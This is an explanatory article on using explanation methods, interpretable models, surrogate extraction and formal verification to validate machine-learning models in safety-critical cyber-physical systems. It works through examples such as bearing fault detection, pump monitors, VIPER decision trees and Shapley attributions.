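# Using explanation tools to validate black-box machine-learning models in safety-critical cyber-physical systems

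## Learned models in physical systems and the limits of test accuracy

A cyber-physical system uses software to sense and control physical equipment. *cyber-physical systems CPS* (2016), a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, describes such systems as interacting networks of physical and computational components, and lists traffic management, manufacturing, health care and energy supply among their uses. Examples include aircraft, cars, robots and water plants. Sensors take a reading, such as a pressure, a speed or a camera image. Software then computes a response, and a motor, valve or brake carries it out, which changes the next reading. Such a system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or severely damage equipment or the environment.

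Traditionally, engineers wrote the software's rules by hand. Machine learning replaces some of those rules with a model fitted to data. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes this change as a move from deduction to induction. A reviewer can read a hand-written rule and compare it with the requirement behind it. A deep neural network, however, may contain millions of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a rule. This is a black-box model, meaning that people cannot follow its computation directly. Post-hoc explanation methods describe a trained model's behaviour without changing the model. Engineers use them to check models before deployment because the usual check, a score on held-back test data, leaves questions about the model unanswered.

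### What the models do

A learned behaviour model is trained on data to predict, classify or control how a physical system behaves. Fault detection is a common use. In *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jutte and Odyurt (2026) trained a neural network to tell from the electrical current a small computer draws whether the computer is running normally, has a faulty cooling fan or is getting too little voltage. The survey *Explainable AI in Manufacturing and Industrial Cyber–Physical Systems* reports that researchers in manufacturing most often apply explanation methods to fault diagnosis and predictive maintenance, and rarely to process control.

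Other models predict the next sensor state. A building model predicts the temperature over the coming hours from the weather, recent room temperatures and heating power. A controller can then test heating schedules on the model before choosing one. In a water plant, the same kind of prediction can serve as an alarm, because a tank level far from the predicted one suggests a fault or an attack.

Perception models identify objects in camera or laser data. In an example from Tambon and colleagues, a self-driving car has to tell a pedestrian from another car or a wall. In learned control, the model's output is the action itself. Tambon and colleagues mention a lane-merging component that learns from feedback on the consequences of its actions. The effects of an error depend on the model's job. Someone else may have hours to notice a fault that a model misses, but a wrong control output moves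 the vehicle at once.

### Verification, validation and kinds of explanation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a finished product meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the product and the specification itself suit the intended use. In NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification checks the product against each "shall" statement in the requirements, and validation checks that it serves its intended purpose in the intended environment.

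If a pump monitor must raise an alarm within ten seconds of the outlet pressure falling below 2 bar, verification checks whether it does, while validation checks whether 2 bar is the right thing to watch for and whether the alarm helps the operators of that particular plant. With learned models, more of the work falls to validation, because nobody can write a complete specification of, for example, what a pedestrian looks like. Tambon and colleagues add that the specification has to cover the training data and the learning process as well as the code. Explanations are also mostly useful for validation, because they can reveal that a model meets its accuracy requirement for a reason that will not hold in service.

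A local explanation accounts for one output, such as an alarm the monitor raised at 14:05. It is usually an attribution, which scores each input by how much it contributed to that output. A global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour, such as which sensors generally drive its alarms. Jha (2021), in *An Overview on the Explainability of Cyber-Physical Systems*, notes that local explanations have a narrower scope but typically give a better grasp of what each input contributes. A validator needs both kinds, because an explanation of one alarm is weak evidence about the next, while a global ranking of sensors mostly reflects ordinary operation and can hide what the model does in a rare condition.

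Some models, such as a short decision tree, a formula with a few terms or a table of rules, need no separate explanation because people can read them directly. Jutte and Odyurt observe that the restrictions on such models often reduce performance. In industry, post-hoc methods dominate. The manufacturing survey found that most explanations came from methods such as SHAP, a family of attribution methods based on Shapley values from game theory, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around one input.

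### Why a high test score is not enough

Developers normally hold back part of their data, train the model on the rest and report how often it is right on the part they held back. This score is a fair estimate of later performance if the test data are independent of the training data and resemble the data the model will receive in service, but both conditions fail easily in physical systems.

Bearings, the parts that let a shaft turn, give the clearest measurements. A damaged bearing vibrates in a characteristic way, but each bearing also has its own vibration signature. If recordings of the same bearing are in both the training and test data, a model can recognise the bearing and return its label without learning anything about faults. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) isolated this effect by keeping each trained network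 fixed and changing only the test data. The score was AUROC, the chance that a network ranks a random signal with a given fault above a random signal without it, so 50% is equivalent to guessing. On the CWRU data, a widely used public collection of bearing recordings, networks that read the raw vibration signal averaged 100% on their training bearings under new loads, but 63% on unseen bearings.

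That set-up is extreme, with three training signals per network. On a more varied data set from the University of Ottawa, adding bearings seen in training to the test set raised the score only from about 87% to 90%, although testing on the later part of the training recordings still raised it to 99.9%. Testing this way is nevertheless common. Of 18 papers from 2025 that Vieira and colleagues examined, eight split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition, such as load, and one did not describe its split. Both methods can put the same bearing in the training and test sets. Seventeen of the 18 papers reported results above 97%.

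A leaky test can also lead engineers to choose the wrong model. In a simulation by the same team, the fault-related features allowed at most 90.3% accuracy. A logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs turned into a probability) exceeded that limit when tested on bearings that were also in the training data, and it looked better than a small decision tree. On new bearings, the tree was more accurate once the training data included four or more bearings.

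Splitting the data by bearing removes this leak, but someone had to know to look for it. Suppose every faulty recording came from a test bench with electrical interference and every healthy one from a quiet bench. The interference would appear in both the training and test data, however the bearings were split, and a model that detected interference would score perfectly. Jutte and Odyurt make the general point that performance metrics cannot reveal a spurious correlation shared by the training and test data. An attribution might reveal it by highlighting a frequency band where no bearing fault should appear.

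Test data may also contain no examples of a dangerous condition. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty of making driverless cars safe to the rarity of safety-critical events combined with the enormous number of ways a traffic scene can vary, and finds the same problem in aerospace. If a dangerous condition occurs on average once in 100,000 cases, a test set of 100,000 independent cases has about a 37% chance of containing no examples of it.

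Rarity also distorts the score when the dangerous cases are present. Vieira and colleagues write accuracy as

accuracy = (1 − p) × (share of healthy cases judged healthy) + p × (share of faults caught),

where p is the share of cases that are faulty. As p shrinks, so does the influence of the faults. Consider an invented pump monitor and a test set of 100,000 one-minute windows, of which 1,000, or 1%, contain the onset of a dangerous fault. Two candidate detectors perform as follows.

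| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught, of 1,000 | 100 | 950 |
| False alarms, of 99,000 healthy windows | 1,100 | 1,950 |
| Correct decisions, of 100,000 | 98,000 | 98,000 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 98% |

Detector A misses nine out of ten dangerous faults but has the same accuracy as detector B. A device that never raises an alarm would be more accurate than either, at 99%.

Any competent evaluation reports the share of faults caught, which reveals the problem with detector A but could still hide one in detector B. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 faults occurred just after a cold start and that these were the 50 detector B missed. Its detection rate is 95% overall but zero at cold start, and engineers would see the zero only if they thought to count cold starts separately. They can break a score down by any condition they think of, but there are very many possible conditions.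 If an explanation showed that detector B relies mainly on motor temperature, which takes minutes to rise, cold starts would be an obvious condition to test. The engineers would still have to run that test to find out whether the detector misses faults there.

Waymo's driverless taxis show how a system can perform well on average yet fail in a specific situation. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January 2026 that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters every week across the United States. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by then the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 occasions on which the cars illegally passed a school bus. These violations barely change a national average, but they happen where children may be crossing the road. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025, but the federal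 road-safety regulator later opened a query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the violations came after the company had declared the fix complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

Not all of this can be attributed to a learned model. In one Austin incident, the car stopped and queried a remote human assistant about whether the bus had active signals, and the assistant wrongly answered no, according to investigators' preliminary findings reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The published accounts do not identify which component failed in the other incidents.

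### What sets physical data apart

Many of the methods for testing and explaining models were developed for collections of separate images or texts. Sensor data arrive as long recordings that developers cut into windows, and neighbouring windows are nearly identical. Vieira and colleagues' Ottawa test set held up to 240 windows from only 24 recordings, so it provided far fewer than 240 independent trials. Explanations are also harder to interpret for sensor data. Viewers immediately understand highlighted pixels on a photograph of a dog, but usually not a highlighted stretch of a vibration trace, and Jha concluded that such overlays represent the continuous behaviour of cyber-physical systems poorly.

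Failures also develop over time. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Whether they stay apart depends on a sequence of manoeuvres by both, so engineers search for failures by simulating complete encounters. An error rate measured per time window is a poor guide to whether the aircraft will stay apart throughout an encounter.

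Industrial plants also measure the same thing many times over. SWaT and WADI, two water testbeds in Singapore with widely used datasets, have 51 and 127 recorded variables respectively, according to *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026). A tank's level, its inflow and the position of its inlet valve carry overlapping information. Two models can therefore depend on different sensors and score the same, and the difference shows only when a sensor sticks or an attacker forges its reading. The overlap complicates explanations too, because there is more than one defensible way to divide credit among sensors whose readings move together. Normal behaviour can also change between the training and the test data. *DAICS* (2020) reported that this happens for some devices in both testbeds and produces false alarms.

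Feedback is the feature of physical systems that static benchmarks miss most completely. A model that steers a car changes what the car's sensors record next, so a small error can lead to situations absent from the training data. Much driving research has nevertheless scored models in open loop, where the model predicts a path and the evaluator compares it with the path a human driver took in a recording. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), by researchers at Baidu, describes a planner that used only the car's own past motion, with no camera or laser input. Its average path error was about 20% lower than that of planners that sensed the road, although those planners did better on collisions. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) then found that planners with cameras also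 relied mostly on the car's own speed and similar data when these were available. The likely reason is that the recorded motion already reflected the human driver's reactions to the road, which are not available when the model itself is driving.

Physical systems offer one large advantage against these difficulties, because physics constrains the answer. Heating a room should not make it colder. The water in a tank changes by what flows in minus what flows out. No comparable law governs how a classifier's output should change across a set of photographs. *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022) applies such a check to several building models by comparing their predictions of a room's temperature with heating, with cooling and with neither. Two neural networks that fitted the data well gave almost the same prediction in all three cases, and sometimes predicted a lower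 temperature with the heating on. They had apparently learned to predict from outside conditions, which is enough for a good score but doesn't help a controller decide how much to heat. A network whose design forces the right response to heating was at least as accurate. A single-zone version of that design, in *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling* (2021), had also predicted lower temperatures as soon as the heating stopped.

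### The order of work

The building example worked because the researchers knew beforehand what heating should do. To validate a model with explanations, engineers likewise begin by writing down which inputs it should depend on and in which direction, and deciding whether the job needs a black box at all. They then compute explanations in a form that suits sensor data and check their fidelity, meaning how closely they match what the model computes. Where a plant's faults are known, engineers can also run a harder test by checking whether the explanation identifies the equipment that failed.

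An explanation that has passed the earlier checks can guide repairs to the model's data or design, and engineers can extend the analysis from single outputs to the whole control loop. Some explanations suggest properties precise enough for formal verification, such as that a model never predicts a lower temperature in response to heating. Verification either proves the property for every input in a stated domain or finds an input that breaks it. The results then go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A regulator reviewing the safety case can ask what each explanation is evidence for.

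## Stating what the model should depend on and choosing the kind of model

Engineers write down what the model should and should not depend on before they compute any explanation. An attribution might assign 40% of a pump monitor's alarm to motor temperature, and whether that is a problem depends on how much the monitor should rely on motor temperature. Engineers who consider this only after seeing the attribution can nearly always find a reason to accept it, because a hot motor often does accompany a failing pump. These expectations also affect the choice of model, because engineers can check some of them just by reading the model if it is simple enough.

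### Kinds of expectation

Expectations come from physical laws, plant drawings, hazard analyses and the people who run the equipment. The table gives five common kinds of expectation, with invented examples for a monitor that turns sensor readings into an alarm score between 0 and 1. A sweep means varying one input in small steps while holding the others fixed, and recording the output at each step.

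| Kind of expectation | Example | Tool that can check it | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of an effect | With all else unchanged, lower outlet pressure never lowers the score | Sweep of pressure from many recorded operating states | Any state from which lower pressure lowers the score |
| Threshold | The alarm comes on as pressure falls through the band from 2.1 to 1.9 bar | Sweep in steps much finer than the band | The alarm switches outside the band, or more than once |
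| Irrelevant sensor | Control-room temperature has no effect | Attribution over many time windows, then a test that swaps in readings from other times | The score changes by more than 0.01 |
| Time lag | Closing the inlet valve affects the score after 5 to 20 seconds | Attribution for each time step, then a test that shifts the valve movement in time | Most of the valve's contribution lies outside that interval |
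| Condition on several inputs | Low flow raises the score only if the valve is open | Sweep of flow at each valve position, or rules extracted from the model | Low flow raises the score with the valve closed |

Attributions appear in only two rows, and only as a preliminary check. An attribution divides one output among the inputs but does not give the output for a different reading, so it cannot answer questions about direction or threshold. A sweep can answer them, but only for the operating states it starts from. Covering every state in the domain requires formal verification.

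Plant sensors overlap, so a monitor may ignore outlet pressure and get the same information from flow and motor current. An expectation about what the model must use should therefore usually name a group of sensors, unless the engineers want it to use a particular one, for example because that sensor is hard to tamper with. Sweeps can also create physically impossible combinations of readings, such as full flow through a closed valve. A strange output for one of these may not matter, but a failed sensor can report such a combination, so the engineers have to decide which ones the model must handle.

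In *Why did you do that?*, Paçacı, Johnson and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to output "stop" or "go" for a simulated car at traffic lights. They generated the training data from written rules, so they knew the correct answers. At amber, the car should stop if it is between 10 and 80 metres from the light and otherwise go. The trained network was 99% accurate. To check its thresholds, they varied the distance in one-metre steps for each colour and found that at amber the network switched to "stop" at 9 metres and back to "go" at 79. These errors cover roughly 1% of all combinations of colour and distance, so they barely affect the accuracy, but the network would fail a requirement that its thresholds match the written ones to within half a metre.

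That sweep needed only 303 queries to cover every combination of three colours and 101 distances. Ten settings for each of the 51 variables in the SWaT water testbed would give 10⁵¹ combinations, so engineers at a plant can sweep only one or two inputs at a time, holding the others at values from a sample of recorded states.

Physical laws can supply the expected answer where nobody has written a rule. When the speed of a centrifugal pump changes, its flow changes in proportion to the speed, its pressure head with the square and its power with the cube. Amin's doctoral thesis, *Bridging the Gap* (2026), used these affinity laws to sort a pump's operating data into categories and compared them with categories based on SHAP explanations of a model that predicts bearing wear. Agreement is reassuring, but when the categories disagree, either the model or the explanation may be wrong, so engineers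 need to check the explanation's fidelity before they conclude that the model is wrong.

### A framework of reliability, validation and verification

*Explainable Machine Learning in Critical Decision Systems* (Wiggerthale and Reich, 2024) reviews how researchers use explanations in systems where a wrong decision can, for example, kill someone or interrupt vital supplies. Based on this review, it proposes a framework called R4VR, which has three layers: reliability, validation and verification.

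Developers work through the layers in that order. For reliability, they use explanations to improve the model, for example by finding bias. For validation, they run the model under real conditions alongside a person who sees an explanation of each prediction and a warning when the model is uncertain. This person can overrule the model, and each correction becomes new training data. For verification, they study when the model was wrong or uncertain and define a permitted range of use. End users go through the layers in reverse. They check that their situation is within the permitted range, use the explanation to judge the prediction, and compare the prediction with their own experience before they decide.

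"Validation" and "verification" have somewhat different meanings here than they usually do in engineering. Validation is a supervised trial, and verification covers only limited ranges of input, because Wiggerthale and Reich consider it impossible to verify a learned model completely. Both the supervisor and the end user have to judge whether an explanation is plausible, and they can compare it with a written list of expectations.

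Wiggerthale and Reich had not yet tried the framework in practice when they published it. A follow-up, *Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework* (2025), applied it to the inspection of steel surfaces. It added a stage for collecting reliable data and no longer required a person to make every final decision, because that was impractical with thousands of images arriving each day. The resulting system left less than 0.1% of images both misclassified and unflagged. Because it combined explanations with uncertainty estimates and several different models, this figure does not measure what the explanations contributed. Steel inspection also allows time for a person to review doubtful images, whereas a learned controller that acts several times a second does not, so nearly all the checking has to happen before deployment.

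### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

R4VR assumes that the model is a black box. Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should instead use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, particularly for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table of temperatures and pressures as opposed to raw pixels. She writes that complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well on such data once analysts have prepared it properly. Her evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The larger gains came from reading the models, which revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose.

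Rudin also argues that explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and users do not know which. Close agreement on outputs also does not show that the explanation uses the same inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so COMPAS may not use race. In the same way, a surrogate could reproduce a pump monitor's alarms from flow readings when the monitor uses pressure, and an engineer who trusted the surrogate would protect the wrong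 sensor.

Her other objections are more practical. A heat map over an image shows which part of the image a classifier uses but not how it uses it. People also find it hard to combine a black box's output with facts it lacks, such as maintenance work that might be in progress at a plant. Models with many inputs are also prone to data errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, and if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms contain a mistake. Similarly, if each of the 127 variables in the WADI water testbed had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, at least one would be wrong about 72% of the time. For a model that used only five of them, the figure would be about 5%. And when a system with an explained black box goes wrong, engineers have to troubleshoot both the black box and the model that explains it.

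Rudin wrote mainly about decisions about people, where a judge or doctor may rely on the explanation of a single case. Engineers who validate a model before deployment can use an explanation as a hint about where to test, as with the pump monitor's cold starts. The test result does not depend on whether the explanation was right, so if one explanation in ten is wrong, the engineers waste some tests. A wrong explanation does more harm when it makes a faulty model look sound, because then nobody runs the test that would have exposed the fault.

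### How additive models work

Rudin describes an interpretable model as one with a constrained form. Designers might, for instance, force the output to rise with a particular input, or require the effects of the inputs to add up. A generalized additive model has the additive form

g(x) = α₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ),

where x₁ to xₚ are the inputs, α₀ is a constant and each f is a curve that gives one input's contribution at each of its values. For a yes-or-no question, the model converts the sum into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−g)). *FlagGAM* (2026) lists several ways to learn the curves. Neural additive models use a separate neural network for each input, while explainable boosting machines, which Microsoft Research developed, use decision trees.

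To fit an explainable boosting machine, the training program divides each input's range into intervals. It then fits a very small tree that uses only the first input, adds a fraction of the tree's output to the model and calculates the remaining error. It repeats these steps for each input in turn, cycling through all the inputs many times. Because each tree uses a single input, the program can add up all the trees for pressure into one lookup table, which is the pressure curve. Engineers can also allow a limited number of tables for pairs of inputs.

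Suppose such a model, with a constant of −4.0, monitors the pump. In one time window, a pressure of 1.8 bar contributes +3.5, a motor temperature of 70 °C contributes +1.0 and the flow contributes −0.2. Adding these to the constant gives 0.3, which corresponds to a fault probability of 57%. These contributions are the model's actual computation, so there is no need to check their fidelity to it. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) therefore calls them exact local explanations.

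Engineers can then check some expectations without a sweep. If the pressure curve never rises as pressure increases, lower pressure never lowers the alarm score, whatever the other sensor readings are. But a model made only of single-input curves cannot represent a rule that low flow matters only if the valve is open, because the change from normal to low flow adds the same amount to the sum at every valve position. A table for flow and valve position together solves this, but engineers then have to include any table that involves pressure when they check the pressure effect.

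A model designed to be readable can still be wrong, or hard to read in practice. If two pressure sensors carry the same information, training may split the effect between them so that each sensor's curve looks odd even though their sum is sensible. Time-series data also multiplies the number of curves. Fifty-one sensors with 60 time steps each would give 3,060 curves, but Rudin cites an estimate that people can handle at most 7 ± 2 things at once. Engineers who want a readable model therefore have to condense each time window into a few quantities, such as average pressure or the strength of vibration in one frequency band.

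### When a readable model costs accuracy

Wiggerthale and Reich make the main reply to Rudin. They write that more explainable models usually predict less accurately, which can lead to more wrong decisions in a critical system, however convincing the explanations are.

Recent results on tabular data suggest that choosing an interpretable model often reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* describes explainable boosting machines as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost, a widely used program for building large ensembles of trees. An interpretable neural network in *XNNTab* (2025) performed as well as XGBoost on two data sets and slightly worse on three others.

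According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose performance on data dominated by interactions among many inputs but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly on small data sets. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) includes 16 artificial tasks designed around known interactions, such as an outcome that occurs when exactly one of two conditions holds. Similarly, engineers who know that a fault shows only in a particular combination of readings can generate data with that combination and test whether a candidate model can learn it.

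Engineers who have already trained a black box can also estimate how much it relies on interactions between inputs. A partial dependence curve gives the black box's average prediction at each value of one input, and engineers can add up these curves and measure what the sum misses. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) prove in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that if the inputs are independent, the sum is the best possible additive summary of the black box, so no additive model could reproduce what it misses. The result fails when the inputs depend on one another, as sensor readings in a plant usually do, and the estimate is then only a rough guide.

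The choice among readable models matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 of them on 216 real data sets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression did best at predicting numerical values. Training took significantly longer for models whose size is explicitly minimised.

Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, suits physical systems well because engineers can compare the formula with a known law. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, describe a version called SINDy, which starts with a library of candidate terms and keeps the fewest needed to describe how a system changes. For a water tank, it should find that the level rises at a rate of (inflow − outflow) / floor area. If the floor area is 20 m², the coefficients should be 0.05 for inflow and −0.05 for outflow, and an engineer can see immediately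 if they are not. In scientific work, Vinuesa and colleagues would accept some loss of accuracy for a model that exposes the underlying mechanism. In a safety monitor, the less accurate model may miss faults, so engineers need to know where it loses accuracy.

The most direct way to find out whether a black box is needed is to train a readable model and a black box on the plant's own data and compare how many dangerous faults each catches on machines not in the training data. Rudin accepts black boxes as a baseline for this comparison. If the readable model catches as many faults, there is little reason to deploy the black box. If it catches fewer, the cases it missed may help identify a useful input or pair of inputs that it lacks, and adding it may close the gap.

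Interpretable models compare less well with black boxes on camera images. Rudin believes that designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but an engineer could not tell from a separate curve for each pixel whether a pedestrian is in the road. Engineers are therefore most likely to need a black box for perception.

### Surrogates

Engineers who keep the black box can fit a readable model, called a surrogate, to imitate it. They run the black box on many inputs and train the surrogate on its outputs instead of the true answers. Then they measure how often, or how closely, the two models agree on held-out inputs. Like other explanations, a surrogate can be global or local, and LIME fits local ones.

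Paçacı and colleagues used a surrogate to put their traffic-light network's behaviour into words. They took the points where the network's decision changed and used a tool to search for a short logic program consistent with them. The tool could not handle all three colours at once, so they restricted it to red. The resulting program correctly gives "stop" below 60 metres and "go" from 60 metres on. However, their English version of the program swaps the two actions, so the car goes when it is close to a red light. A reviewer who read only the English would report a dangerous fault that neither the network nor the program has. Engineers therefore need to check both the surrogate and its final wording against the model.

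### How VIPER extracts a decision tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built surrogates to prove properties of them. Their method, VIPER, converts a neural controller into a decision tree, which chooses an action by comparing one input at a time with a threshold. The controller is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a total reward. VIPER also needs an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward the controller will receive if it takes action a in state s and then continues as usual. V(s) is the same estimate for the action the controller would choose.

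A tree fitted only to recordings of the controller would have no examples of the states that the tree's own errors lead to. VIPER avoids this by fitting trees in rounds.

1. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches. In the first round this is the neural controller, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Look up which action the neural controller would take in each of these states, and add the results to those from earlier rounds.
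3. Give each state the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a), which is the gap between the controller's choice and the worst available action.
4. Draw a new training set in which each state's chance of selection is proportional to its weight.
5. Fit a decision tree to this set with a standard algorithm.
6. After the last round, test all the trees and keep the best one.

The weights make the tree most accurate where mistakes do the most harm. Suppose that close to an obstacle, braking is worth 100 and accelerating 0, while on an empty road the best action is worth 100 and the worst 99. The weights are the differences, 100 and 1, so the state near the obstacle is 100 times as likely to enter the training set.

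On the video game Pong, with positions and speeds as inputs instead of pixels, a tree with 769 nodes matched the neural controller's perfect score. DAGGER, an earlier method that doesn't use the weights, needed 7,967 nodes. On a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored about 4% less than the neural controller.

Bastani and colleagues then analysed the finished trees mathematically. They used two more test systems: a simplified Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent, and cart-pole, in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright.

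| Tree | What the analysis established | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong, 31 nodes | After a repair, the paddle never misses the ball | No friction, and a minimum vertical ball speed |
| Cart-pole, 3 nodes | The pole stays up for the first ten time steps | Linear approximation of the motion |
| Cart-pole, 3 nodes, trained from a different controller | The system settles at its target from any start within 0.03 of it in every variable | More detailed, but still approximate, equations of motion |
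| Atari Pong, 769 nodes | The action stays the same for all inputs within a calculated distance of five chosen states | No result about winning the game |

The simplified Pong tree had played perfectly in testing, but an automatic solver found a failure. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. The team added a rule at the top of the tree for this case and proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each of these proofs took less than five seconds. Despite the high score on cart-pole, neither the network nor the tree extracted from it was stable in the control engineer's sense of settling at the target, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. The team had to extract a new tree from a classical controller with a stability guarantee.

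Bastani and colleagues also proved that a related algorithm, Q-DAGGER, comes close to the original controller's performance under certain conditions. The theorem does not cover decision trees, for which VIPER is a heuristic. The results in the table do not rely on the theorem, because they come from analyzing each finished tree directly.

People may not be able to understand a tree that a solver can analyse. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this criticism of VIPER. A person can trace the conditions that led to one action but cannot work through a deep tree themselves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

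### When a proof about a surrogate carries over

If engineers deploy the repaired Pong tree, the proof applies to the system in use. If they deploy the neural network and keep the tree as an explanation, it does not, because the network may act differently in some state. To transfer a proof, they need a bound on the difference between the two models that holds for every input in the domain. Let f be the black box, g the surrogate and c a limit that the output must not exceed. If

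g(x) ≤ c − ε and |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the domain,

then f(x) ≤ c for every x in the domain as well. A high average fidelity is no substitute for the bound.

Suppose a controller sets the pressure in a pipe and must never command more than 10 bar. Engineers prove that its surrogate never commands more than 9.6 bar, then compare the two on 10,000 random inputs and find a largest difference of 0.3 bar. This comparison doesn't prove that the controller stays within the limit, because it can miss rare inputs. If one input in 50,000 falls in a region where the controller commands 11 bar and the surrogate 9.5, there is about an 82% chance that all 10,000 test inputs miss that region. A proof that the difference never exceeds 0.3 bar would guarantee that the controller never commands more than 9.9 bar. A proven bound of 0.5 bar would not be enough, because the controller might still command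 up to 10.1 bar.

Some properties of the surrogate transfer to the black box only in a weaker form. Suppose the surrogate's output never falls as an input rises, and the two models' outputs are proven to differ by at most 0.3 bar. The black box's output can still fall by up to 0.6 bar as that input rises. When the outputs are discrete actions such as "brake" and "accelerate", any disagreement may be dangerous. If a controller makes ten decisions a second, a surrogate that agrees with it on 99.9% of them still disagrees about once every 100 seconds. In a control loop, one disagreement can also put the system in a state it would never have reached under the surrogate.

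Proving a bound on the difference between a surrogate and the black box means analysing the black box over its whole domain, which the surrogate was supposed to avoid. Wiggerthale and Reich suggest that developers apply formal methods to local surrogates to define a model's permitted range. They also describe work in which Khan and colleagues derived a decision tree from a black-box cancer classifier and formally checked the tree's decisions. Without such a bound, the results of these checks apply only to the surrogates.

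A counterexample is much easier to transfer from the surrogate to the black box than a proof, because engineers can run the black box on the one input that makes the surrogate fail. Bastani and colleagues report that the original network did not share the failure they found in the simplified Pong tree. They add that they cannot tell whether the network fails in other states.

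## Computing an explanation for sensor data

Engineers who keep a black-box model can explain its outputs one at a time. Suppose an overheating detector reads a motor's temperature T, current I and fan speed F, and gives an alarm score between 0 and 1. The score averages 0.10 on recordings of normal operation. At one moment it reaches 0.90, and the engineers want to know how much each reading contributed to the difference of 0.80.

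Many attribution methods remove inputs and record how the output changes. A trained model needs a value for every input, so the program removes the temperature, for example, by substituting values from other recordings and averaging the model's scores. The inputs that keep their actual values are called known inputs. The table gives this invented detector's average score for each combination of known inputs.

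| Known inputs | None | T | I | F | T and I | T and F | I and F | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

### Shapley values and SHAP

The simplest method, occlusion, removes one input at a time. Without T, the score falls from 0.90 to 0.30, a drop of 0.60. The drops for I and F are 0.40 and 0.10. These add up to 1.10, which is more than the whole rise, because temperature and current reinforce each other and occlusion counts their joint effect twice. Adding a single input when no others are known gives gains of 0.30 for T, 0.20 for I and 0 for F. These add up to only 0.50, which is less than the whole rise, because they leave out the joint effects.

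The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. To compute it for a model, a program goes through every order in which the inputs could become known and averages what each input adds to the model's output.

| Order | T adds | I adds | F adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, I, F | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| T, F, I | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| I, T, F | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
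| I, F, T | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| F, T, I | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| F, I, T | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Each row adds up to 0.80, so the averages do too. Many orders share the same steps, and a formula that groups them is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ],

where d is the number of inputs, v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S are known, and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain input i. For T, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for I alone, 1/6 for F alone and 1/3 for I and F together. This gives 0.30/3 + 0.50/6 + 0.40/6 + 0.60/3 = 0.45.

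The shares do not show how the inputs work together. Knowing both temperature and current raises the score by 0.70, which is 0.20 more than the sum of their separate gains, and the Shapley value splits this extra equally between them. A detector that added 0.45 for temperature, 0.30 for current and 0.05 for fan speed would have the same shares, but it would score 0.55 instead of 0.40 when only the temperature is known. Engineers who expect a reading to matter only in combination with another therefore need the average scores as well as the shares.

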